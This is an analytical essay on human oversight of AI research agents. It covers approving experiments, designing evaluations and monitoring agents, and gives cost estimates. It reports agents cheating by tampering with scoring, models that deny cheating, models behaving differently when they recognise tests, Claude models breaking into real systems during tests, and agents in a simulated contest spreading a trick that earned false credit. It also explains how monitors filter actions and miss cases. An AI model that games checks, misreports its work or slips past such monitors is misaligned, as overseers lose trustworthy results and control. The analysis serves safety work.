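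Someone has to be watching an agent to interrupt it. Agents at OpenAI still needed at least one intervention in more than half of their longer successful tasks. If nobody is awake, an agent may work all night on a misunderstanding that a person could have corrected in a minute. Software that blocks dangerous actions as they happen can make an unattended run safer, but it won't detect that an experiment has become pointless.

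Human review of experiments is probably most useful at the planning stage. Users evidently find more to object to in plans, and a single objection at that stage can prevent many bad runs.

### How good AI judgement about research is

If models could judge which experiments are worth running, people could also leave more of these plans to them. Chan and colleagues cite an early study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

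Anthropic tested a similar skill on its researchers' real work. It collected Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher had taken a detour. It then gave Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

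These figures do not show that Claude makes better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose 129 moments at which the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of winning. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's decision had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

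The two results allow a rough estimate for a researcher's decisions in general. If a share d of them are weak and the rest are strong, the model wins

overall share = 0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

If a quarter of the decisions are weak, the model wins 31% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if at least 68% of them were weak. The estimate is crude because many decisions fall somewhere in between.

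The judging may also have favoured the models. The judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had carried out the model's step, so the judge couldn't know whether it would have led to one too. The judge was also a Claude, and Goel and colleagues found that judges prefer answers from models that resemble them. The comparison between models is more trustworthy, since all of them faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. The models have probably improved, but the amount is uncertain because, with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

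A lab could already use such a model for second opinions. If it suggested an alternative at every decision, researchers could take the good suggestions and ignore the rest. The benefit would depend on whether they recognise a better idea when they are about to make a mistake, which Anthropic's study didn't test.

Agents do much better when people have already decided what counts as success. In Anthropic's April project on weak supervision, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents could submit ideas to a server and receive an objective score at any time. Each training run took less than two hours, so a bad idea wasted little time. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company deliberately picked a problem with a single, objective score, and most alignment problems are much less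 neat.

People contributed less to the choice of individual experiments. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the researchers. Agents performed worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents without a fixed sequence behaved more like expert researchers, and tested an idea with little compute before starting a full training run.

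Chen and colleagues found that human guidance didn't help in their later project either. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. Agents that started from one of these ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents' best methods also beat the human ideas, but the comparison was uneven because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results, and they had up to 48 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those prices, having agents quickly test many mediocre ideas can be worth more than starting with one good idea.

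When a problem has a reliable score and experiments need few resources, people add little by approving runs one at a time and are more useful in deciding what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

OpenAI's figures are weak evidence of the same division of labour, in which people still do the planning. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output in August, which Fortune (2026) describes as a minimal share of the work that researchers hand off. But OpenAI counted tokens, and a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. An agent could redirect a whole team with a ten-line recommendation that would hardly affect this measure. Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct measure, which is to record, whenever people sign off on a major training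 run, whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged.

### Whether to believe the results

The easiest way to follow 500 experiments is to read the agents' summaries, but this is safe only if the summaries are true. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

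OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

These rates don't translate directly into a share of false research results. Deleting another team's file is serious but needn't distort any finding, and Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios in which an agent has some opportunity to cheat. Chen and colleagues measured cheating in actual research by having a model check 1,601 records of their agents' work. It found cheating in 2.4% of the records, which they excluded. Such checks can miss cases, so AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates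 from its own automated monitor as lower bounds.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and most would not admit it when asked. But the range in Gray Swan's results shows that a lab can reduce the problem considerably by choosing its model carefully. A summary from an agent that cheats in one run out of 125 deserves much more trust than one from an agent that cheats in most runs.

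An honest result may also fail to carry over to other tasks or models. The agents' best method in the April project, developed on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic tried only one idea at that scale and suspects that the trial had limitations. Still, a lab that had used the 97% to predict gains in its own models would have expected too much.

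Chen and colleagues took several precautions that other labs could copy. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and the system then locked the text so the agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The operating system kept one set of test questions out of the agents' reach. On those questions, the leading method outperformed the untrained model for all ten faults. The approach requires a good test that the agents haven't seen, and many areas of research have no such test.

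People can also inspect the agents' methods, and so far this is manageable. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect inspection to become harder if agents learn only to raise scores, because the agents could then find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

### A night with 501 proposals

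Suppose a lab's agents propose 500 small experiments and one large one at 10 p.m., and the person who approves experiments arrives at 8 a.m. Each small run trains a model for half an hour on one GPU, so together they use 250 GPU-hours. The large run needs 1,000 GPUs for three days, or 72,000 GPU-hours.

The small runs shouldn't wait for a person's approval. They fit the first row of the permission list, and 25 GPUs can finish them by morning. If a person spent five minutes on each, the reading alone would take about 42 hours. Waiting would also slow the agents' learning. They might run the experiments in five rounds of 100, each building on the last. A round takes two hours, so all five fit into one night, but they would take five days if each round needed approval in the morning. Any small run that needs new data or network access can wait for the person without delaying the others.

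The large run needs a person, but it may not have to wait for one. Suppose that one in ten proposals of this size has a flaw that makes the result useless, and that the reviewer always notices. The average losses are then:

| What the lab does | Average loss in GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Waits until 8 a.m. with the machines idle | 10,000 |
| Waits, while other jobs use 85% of the capacity | 1,500 |
| Starts at once, and stops the run at 8 a.m. if it is flawed | 1,000 |
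| Starts at once, with no review at all | 7,200 |

The 85% is the share of freed capacity that other models took up after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August. By this measure, it is well worth reviewing the run but not worth delaying it until the review is done. Starting at once wastes ten hours of computing only if the run turns out to be flawed, whereas leaving machines idle wastes ten hours every time. If other jobs could use all of the capacity, waiting would waste no computing power and would only delay the result.

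The calculation covers cost but not safety. If the large run needs a new source of data or access to other systems, it has to wait for approval, because stopping it at 8 a.m. might be too late. Training at the frontier of the lab's abilities also has to wait, because it needs a capability gate. The lab can shorten the wait by keeping someone on call or having agents submit large proposals before people go home.

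In the morning, the person has 500 results to review. Suppose that ten of the ideas really work, that a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, and that four agents cheated, which matches the rate of the best model in Gray Swan's tests. The first list of successes then has about 38 entries, 24 of which are there by luck. The agents can rerun all 38 with new random settings for 19 GPU-hours, which removes nearly all of the lucky results. Rerunning doesn't remove the results obtained by cheating, because a trick that raised the score once will usually do so again.

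| Share of runs in which the agent cheats | False results from cheating | List after the rerun | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 4 | 15 | 67% |
| 4.1% | 21 | 32 | 31% |
| 62.8% | 314 | 324 | 3% |

The table probably overstates the problem because it counts every cheat as producing a convincing score. It does show why a low rate of cheating can still matter. Few honest experiments succeed, so even a few cheats make up a large share of the apparent successes. Hidden test questions would remove some of the cheats, and a model could check the code behind the remaining results. A person who spent half an hour on each result could examine 15 in a day and then decide which ones other teams may use. Examining 324 would take a month, and the lab should replace the model before asking anyone to review that many.

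## Designing the evaluations that models must pass

Labs use evaluations, or tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to compare training methods, to measure how reliable an AI reviewer is, and to judge whether a model is safe to use. Suppose a lab wants to know whether its next model will admit its own mistakes when it writes up research. Someone has to work through five steps to find out:

| Step | In this example | How it can go wrong |
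|---|---|---|
| Choose what matters | Admitting mistakes | The lab overlooks something worse, such as inventing results |
| Turn it into tasks | Records of 100 experiments, each with an error, for the model to write up as its own | The errors are easier to spot than those in real research |
| Build the environment | Files, tools and a simulated colleague who wants the write-up | The model can tell that the colleague isn't real |
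| Write the scoring rule | A write-up passes if it mentions the error | A model passes by listing every error it can imagine |
| Check what the score means | Find out why some write-ups left the error out | The lab takes a model that never noticed the error for a dishonest one |

AI already does much of the work of writing tasks, building environments and scoring. Choosing what to measure and checking what a score means are harder to hand over to AI, because neither has known correct answers to check its work against.

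### Tests that AI designs

METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably clear this bar and still not be worth building.

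*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026), which tested agents on research problems in theoretical physics, reports a similar weakness. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents that have to come up with new problems concentrate on details that a human might find uninteresting. Test designers often have to replace a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting, and agents are also poor at this. The researchers could not quantify these impressions, and they make no claim about future models.

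AI is better at turning a chosen aim into individual tasks. For *VeriMath* (2026), mathematics educators reviewed AI-written exam questions without knowing which system had produced them. Most of the questions were correct and tested the intended part of the curriculum. Far fewer passed the review, because a question also needed at least 4 out of 5 for both its difficulty level and its clarity. School mathematics is very different from AI research, but a lab's evaluation tasks also need the right difficulty. If every model solves all the tasks, or none of them, the lab can't tell which model is better.

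### Automated behavioural tests

AI now does most of the work of turning an idea for a behavioural test into a score. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this. A researcher describes a scenario, and an auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools in a long conversation with the model under test. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or flattery. Testing an idea this way takes only minutes of a researcher's time. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

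Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model through 181 scenarios with two different auditors, producing 362 conversations per model. Three judges scored each conversation, giving 1,086 scores. At ten minutes per conversation, a person would need about 60 hours to read one model's conversations.

People still shape the scenarios. Petri's developers spend most of their time listing behaviours and situations to test. They then read transcripts to see whether the auditor behaved as they intended. If a description is vague, the auditor tends to invent implausible details, so people have to add background information or rule out particular actions.

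Anthropic's other tool, Bloom, generates its own scenarios from a description of a behaviour. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* summarises the validation, in which Anthropic instructed models to show ten quirks and checked whether Bloom could tell these models apart from ordinary ones. It could for nine of the quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, and the ordinary model turned out to promote itself about as often, so Bloom's scores were probably right, but people had to read the transcripts to find this out.

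Ten quirks are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Even detecting all ten would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that Bloom detects at least 74% of such quirks. People had also thought of these quirks beforehand, so the result is little evidence of how well Bloom detects faults that nobody is looking for.

Anthropic compared 11 judge models with people's labels on 40 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.1 matched the labels most closely. Even a judge that matched all 40 labels could be wrong up to 7% of the time. In guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against expert labels, considering a grader model different from the one under test, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand.

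### Answer keys and scoring rules

A test's reference answers can be wrong, even though a test with definite answers seems easier to trust than a judge's opinion of a conversation. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists, which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less to solve. Formulas are hard to compare automatically because the same formula can take many forms, so the team added numerical values to the questions. One problem was to calculate how quickly axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons in a solid. The added values changed the answer from a formula to two numbers that a program can check.

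OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3. Several more of its answers initially differed from the answer key, but when the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra was right in every one of these cases. The problem it missed involves some play on the terms in the question, and no other model solved it either.

A lab that rechecks its answer key only where a strong model disagrees with it will miss any errors the model shares. Its corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it. To avoid this bias, experts would also have to recheck some answers on which the model and the key agree.

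Errors in an answer key can also hide how good models have become. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations and that models had nearly mastered the leading benchmarks.

*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, cautions that a matching numerical answer doesn't establish that the analytical argument behind it is valid. Comparing numbers is enough to test whether agents can calculate, but a lab that wants to rely on their derivations would have to examine those too.

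The scoring rule can matter as much as the answer key. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into sets of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, and scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough.

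Some of the drop is simple arithmetic. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of k right answers in a row = p^k

A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time gets four in a row right 89% of the time, but a hundred in a row only 5% of the time.

The best rule for scoring repeated attempts depends on what the lab wants to know. If it wants to know whether a model could break into a secure system, the test should count the best attempt, because one success in a hundred is already a problem. For a model that will watch training runs, the worst attempt matters more, since one lapse in a hundred may ruin a run. A program can apply either rule, but someone has to decide what the score is for.

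Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries. This excluded most questions that models find easy, so the 86% doesn't describe simple questions in general.

### Tests that models outgrow

Even a sound evaluation becomes less useful over time. One reason is saturation, which happens when models do so well on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them.

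METR tracks progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours, on new, harder tasks, by November 2026.

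A set of tasks stops being useful at the latest when the horizon reaches the longest of them:

months left = 3.6 × log₂(longest task / current horizon)

The task designers also need people to do the tasks, to find out how long each one takes. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and assumes 50 new tasks, each attempted by two people at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for a researcher.

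| Length of the new tasks | Months left | Human working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 3.6 | 5,400 hours | $0.8 million |
| 108 hours | 7.2 | 10,800 hours | $1.6 million |
| 216 hours | 10.8 | 21,600 hours | $3.2 million |
| 432 hours | 14.4 | 43,200 hours | $6.5 million |

Each additional 3.6 months that the test must last doubles its cost. If the test takes six months to build, the 108-hour tasks will last only about five weeks after that.

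Scores become imprecise well before then. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, progress from the low end of that interval to the high end would take 13 months.

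The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress, if the estimates of human working time are systematically wrong. Equal multiples also don't mean equal difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

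Longer tasks also won't fix a mismatch between the test and real work. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and mostly leave out generating and prioritising research ideas. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's own tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, and says that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an algorithm.

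Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap by comparing horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that labs had published about their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because he converted his benchmark figures from a general index of ability rather than measuring them directly. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

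A lab can keep adding new tasks instead. *PHYRD* plans to draw problems from newly published physics research. Agents can draft the new problems, but someone has to recheck the theoretical premises, reference derivations and scoring criteria for each update. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the updates have to be frequent.

### Tests that models recognise

Evaluations also become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. A model that detects a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so Anthropic tried to make Petri's conversations more realistic. People rewrote the scenarios, for instance by removing statements that implied nobody was watching. A separate model also checked the auditor's planned actions and sent back any that looked implausible to be rewritten.

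Among Claude models, rewriting the scenarios reduced the tested model's remarks that it was in a test by a median of 21.7%. The automatic check reduced them by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%, which left more than half of the remarks. The combined reduction is close to the figure of about 51% expected if the two methods worked independently, so they seem to remove mostly different clues.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. People who read the transcripts concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities for misconduct, which now came later and among mundane material. A lab that looked only at the scores would have taken the drop as a sign of restraint.

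The reductions also cover only the awareness that models state in their reasoning. Anthropic expects realism to reduce unstated awareness too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and varied who the model seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do so. A drop in how often models mention being tested may therefore not mean that they notice it less often.

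A model can also mistake a real environment for a test, which is more dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real.

More realistic tests could make this mistake more likely, because the better a simulation is, the harder it is for a model to tell real systems from simulated ones. The lab therefore can't rely on the model to respect the boundary and has to make sure before every run that the test machine can't reach outside systems. A program can check this in seconds, but someone has to ensure that no test starts without the check.

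### Who should choose what to measure

The argument for having people choose what to measure rests on ability and authority. The claim about ability is that models can't yet identify which tests are worth having. METR's and the physicists' experience supports this, but METR's ratings rose noticeably within a year, so the claim may not hold for long.

The claim about authority doesn't depend on how capable models are. Suppose a safeguard blocks most dangerous biology questions but also 5% of legitimate ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how people weigh the harm to researchers against the risk to everyone else. Even if a model could estimate both effects better than any person, that wouldn't entitle it to make the decision.

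Models do increasingly spot gaps that people miss. Astra's answers exposed errors in the physicists' answer key, and an automated analysis found two questions in the same test that left a convention unspecified. The team had found neither problem before the final runs. But noticing that an important test is missing altogether is harder than finding defects in an existing one, and METR's results suggest that models are only beginning to be useful there.

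People have blind spots too. Kelly and colleagues started with social media posts about embarrassing failures and kept only questions on which a failure by a leading model would seem absurd. This selects for failures that surprise people, which may not be the most harmful ones. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that $50,000 in prizes is available to people who find more tasks that leading models fail. An AI system that searched records of real use for harmful errors might find different and more important failures.

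The argument and the objection are compatible if models propose tests and people decide. Proposing a bad test wastes a few minutes of someone's time, whereas dropping a test or lowering its pass mark can let a dangerous model through. So it seems sensible to let models suggest as many tests as people can review, but require a person's approval to remove or weaken one.

Adding tests also makes it more likely that a sound model will fail one. If a lab runs 200 tests and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a sound model, that model will fail at least one of them 87% of the time. Staff would get used to approving models that failed tests. People therefore also need to choose which proposed tests to adopt. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 50 proposals a week would take one person about a day and a half, which a lab can easily manage.

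### When a model tests its successor

In *Petri 2.0*, one of the two auditors, one of the three judges, and some of the models being tested were Claude models. As AI does more of the evaluation, models will increasingly help write the tests that their successors have to pass.

This creates a conflict of interest even if the model isn't trying to help its successor. A model is unlikely to propose a test for a fault it doesn't recognise as one. If it treats a certain kind of overstatement as normal, it won't test for it, and a successor that has learned from its writing may well overstate in the same way. The judging has the same weakness, since Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. A model that was trying to help its successor pass could leave out a test, and reviewers would find a missing test much harder to notice than a bad one.

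Using models from several companies as auditors and judges helps a lab check for bias. *Petri 2.0* used auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the Claude judge consistently rated Claude models better than the other two judges did, the lab would have reason to discount the Claude judge's scores. But a lab may not want a competitor's system to examine an unreleased model.

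The lab can also train a known fault into a copy of the new model and see whether the tests detect it, much as Anthropic did with Bloom's quirks. As with planted code defects, the fault should come from people or another company's model, not from the predecessor.

The lab also has a conflict of interest, since it wants its model to pass. Outsiders can run Petri because it is open source, and the UK's AISI used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. But published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models, which can then recognise them more easily.

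Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors find it hard to criticise a company's staff when they work alongside them and join them for drinks. Chiodo also thinks that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which few outside groups could provide. A small outside team could still write test questions that neither the lab's staff nor its models have seen. It would have to replace the questions after each use, because the lab's computers would then have a record of them.

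## Monitoring training runs and research agents

Evaluations test a model under conditions that a lab has arranged. Monitoring follows actual training runs and the ordinary work of agents, where a mistake can do damage straight away. A lab has three things to watch, and it is much easier to tell that something is wrong with some of them than with others:

| What the lab watches | Records | A warning sign | Who can usually interpret it |
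|---|---|---|---|
| The health of a training run | Error messages, hardware status, and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data | The loss jumps, or machines stop responding | Software or an agent |
| The behaviour a model is learning | The model's answers and reasoning during training | Scores rise because of a trick | A model, if the fault is a known one |
| The actions of research agents | Commands, edited files, messages and reasoning | An agent deletes a file that another team uses | A model in clear cases, people in the rest |

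### Crashes and loss curves

Training loss should fall as a run goes on, so a program can sound an alarm when the loss jumps. If a run on 1,000 GPUs crashes at 2 a.m. and the responsible engineer arrives at 8 a.m., the lab loses 6,000 GPU-hours to idle time, along with any progress since the last saved copy. Software that restarts the run within ten minutes cuts the idle time to about 170 GPU-hours.

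Restarting a job doesn't help if the cause of the failure is still there, but agents can increasingly find the cause too. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while such work would normally take two to three days.

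This is one success that the company chose to report, but people can easily check a repair like this by seeing whether the jobs still crash. AI can therefore probably take over monitoring the health of training runs more completely than any other part of monitoring. But a smooth loss curve is little evidence of what the model is learning, since the curve may look healthy even while the model is learning to flatter its users.

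### Checking before or after the action

Live monitoring checks an agent's action before it takes effect and can block it. Offline monitoring reviews the record of what the agent has already done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy think tank GovAI, describes how companies organise offline monitoring. Separate AI models, called monitors, read the agents' transcripts and flag suspicious activity. People then examine the flagged activity and decide how to respond.

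Only live monitoring can prevent an irreversible action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of such actions, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A reviewer who finds this the next day can tell the website's owner but can't unsend the form. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

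Labs now use too many agents for people to monitor live. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for August, when some 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked their actions before execution. If each agent took one action a minute and a person needed five seconds to judge it, 2,500 people would have to be on duty around the clock. That would take more than 10,000 employees working 40-hour weeks, and five seconds is too short for a careful review. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, people also caught far fewer dangerous commands than an automated check did.

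An automated check has to be fast, because the agent waits for it. *Announcing Watcher Live*, a product page from the safety company Apollo Research, describes a monitor with three stages. Fixed rules first settle 55% of the actions in the company's own traffic, for instance by approving any action that only reads data. A small, cheap model then reviews the rest and escalates about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision.

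Suppose the small model needs one second and the strong one ten. The average delay per action is then

0.45 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.05 seconds

compared with ten seconds if the strong model checked everything. The price is that the strong model never sees what the earlier stages let through, which is why Apollo Research tunes the small model to escalate when in doubt.

False alarms are a bigger burden in live monitoring than in later review. If a monitor wrongly blocked one harmless action in 1,000, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would together face 30 wrongful blocks a minute at the assumed pace. People couldn't resolve that many, so a blocked agent usually has to try another approach or explain its action to the monitor.

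A live monitor has to judge an action before the agent's next steps show what it was for. An agent that opens a file of passwords, for example, may be repairing a login system. A later review covers the whole session and can compare it with others, which matters because agents now work in groups. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that agents hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents, which is one reason Anthropic measures how well it oversees them. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes that the safety properties of single agents often fail to carry over to groups. Labs therefore need both kinds of monitoring. If a live monitor blocks only actions that look clearly dangerous, the later review can look for subtler patterns.

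### How little of it people see

OpenAI has published figures for a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after the fact. IT Brief Australia reports that by March 2026 the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. None triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert and went to the safety and security teams. Many of these came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking the agents to test them.

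A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week. At half an hour each, one person could handle a week's alerts in 23 hours, a little over half a working week.

Human review takes this little time only because software discards nearly everything first. Suppose a lab's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, and further filters reduce these to 50 that people read. At half an hour each, the 50 take 25 hours. Reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, the work of 1,250 full-time reviewers. Even if the reviewers judge their 50 cases perfectly, the outcome depends mostly on whether the filters were right to discard the other 99,950.

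The same kind of filtering also lets a lab search far more records than it could before. After Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and found three such cases. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search and found a fourth. An automated pass over the 481 million transcripts selected about 9.2 million for a second, closer automated pass. People would have needed 4.6 million hours to read even those 9.2 million. All four cases came from tests that the same outside partner had built.

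These numbers also show that a rate can be misleading. At the first search's rate of three cases in 141,000 runs, 481 million transcripts would contain about 10,000 cases, yet the wider search added only one. The first search presumably covered the runs where such incidents were most likely, and the second may have missed some. A lab that publishes a rate of blocked actions or flagged transcripts therefore has to explain what it counted.

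### The cases nobody flagged

The number of alerts cannot show how many cases the monitors missed, because a lab with few alerts may have either well-behaved agents or poor monitors.

OpenAI's evidence is that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 20 of them obviously. Employees report ten of the obvious cases, and the monitor flags all 20 but no others. The monitor has then caught every case that employees reported, but only 20% of the misbehavior.

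Anthropic uses artificial transcripts that contain the kind of harmful actions a misaligned model might take. This is the monitoring version of planting defects, and it is better evidence because the lab knows the right answers. But according to GovAI, Anthropic reports only how often the monitors flag these transcripts, although later filters may still discard them. If monitors flag 95% of the artificial attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them, the whole process catches

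0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 68%

GovAI therefore wants companies to report the share of attacks that reaches people, the share that those people escalate, the share of agents' work that monitors cover, and the time between an attack and its detection. The percentages will mean little unless the artificial attacks resemble real ones. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about offline monitoring, so they are being criticized partly because they have disclosed more than other companies.

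A lab can also have people read a random sample of the transcripts the filters discarded. In the example above, reading 300 of the 99,950 would take 150 hours. If none of the 300 contained real misconduct, the lab could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the discarded transcripts do, but 1% would still be nearly 1,000 cases a week. Random sampling finds common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, so for rare and serious misconduct a lab has to rely mainly on planted cases.

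Outsiders could check both. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would report incidents and track the company's monitoring figures.

### Half an hour at a simulated conference

Detection time matters more in monitoring than in the other oversight functions, because agents keep working while a warning goes unread. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment that shows what can happen during that delay. In a simulated mathematics conference, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 problems. The agents could post on a public board, message each other, and read every accepted solution in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating. They could also send complaints to the organisers, but nobody was reading these as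 they came in.

The agents solved 37 problems correctly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing. The trick spread through the library and later through messages. Within 27 minutes of its discovery, the agents had credit for all 34 remaining problems.

Only 14 of the 100 agents used the trick, five of them after some hesitation. Another 24 refused and protested. They warned other agents, filed bug reports, and in several cases proposed a technical fix. The other 62 never noticed because the episode ended so quickly. The organisers therefore had plenty of accurate warnings, but Frontier stresses that people read them only afterwards.

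The next table estimates what reading the complaints sooner would have saved. It assumes that the first complaint arrived as soon as the trick appeared, that the false results came at a steady pace, and that whoever read the complaint would have stopped the contest at once.

| How often someone reads the complaints | Average delay | False results by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3 |
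| Every 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 9 |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 26 |
| Once a day | 12 hours | 34 |

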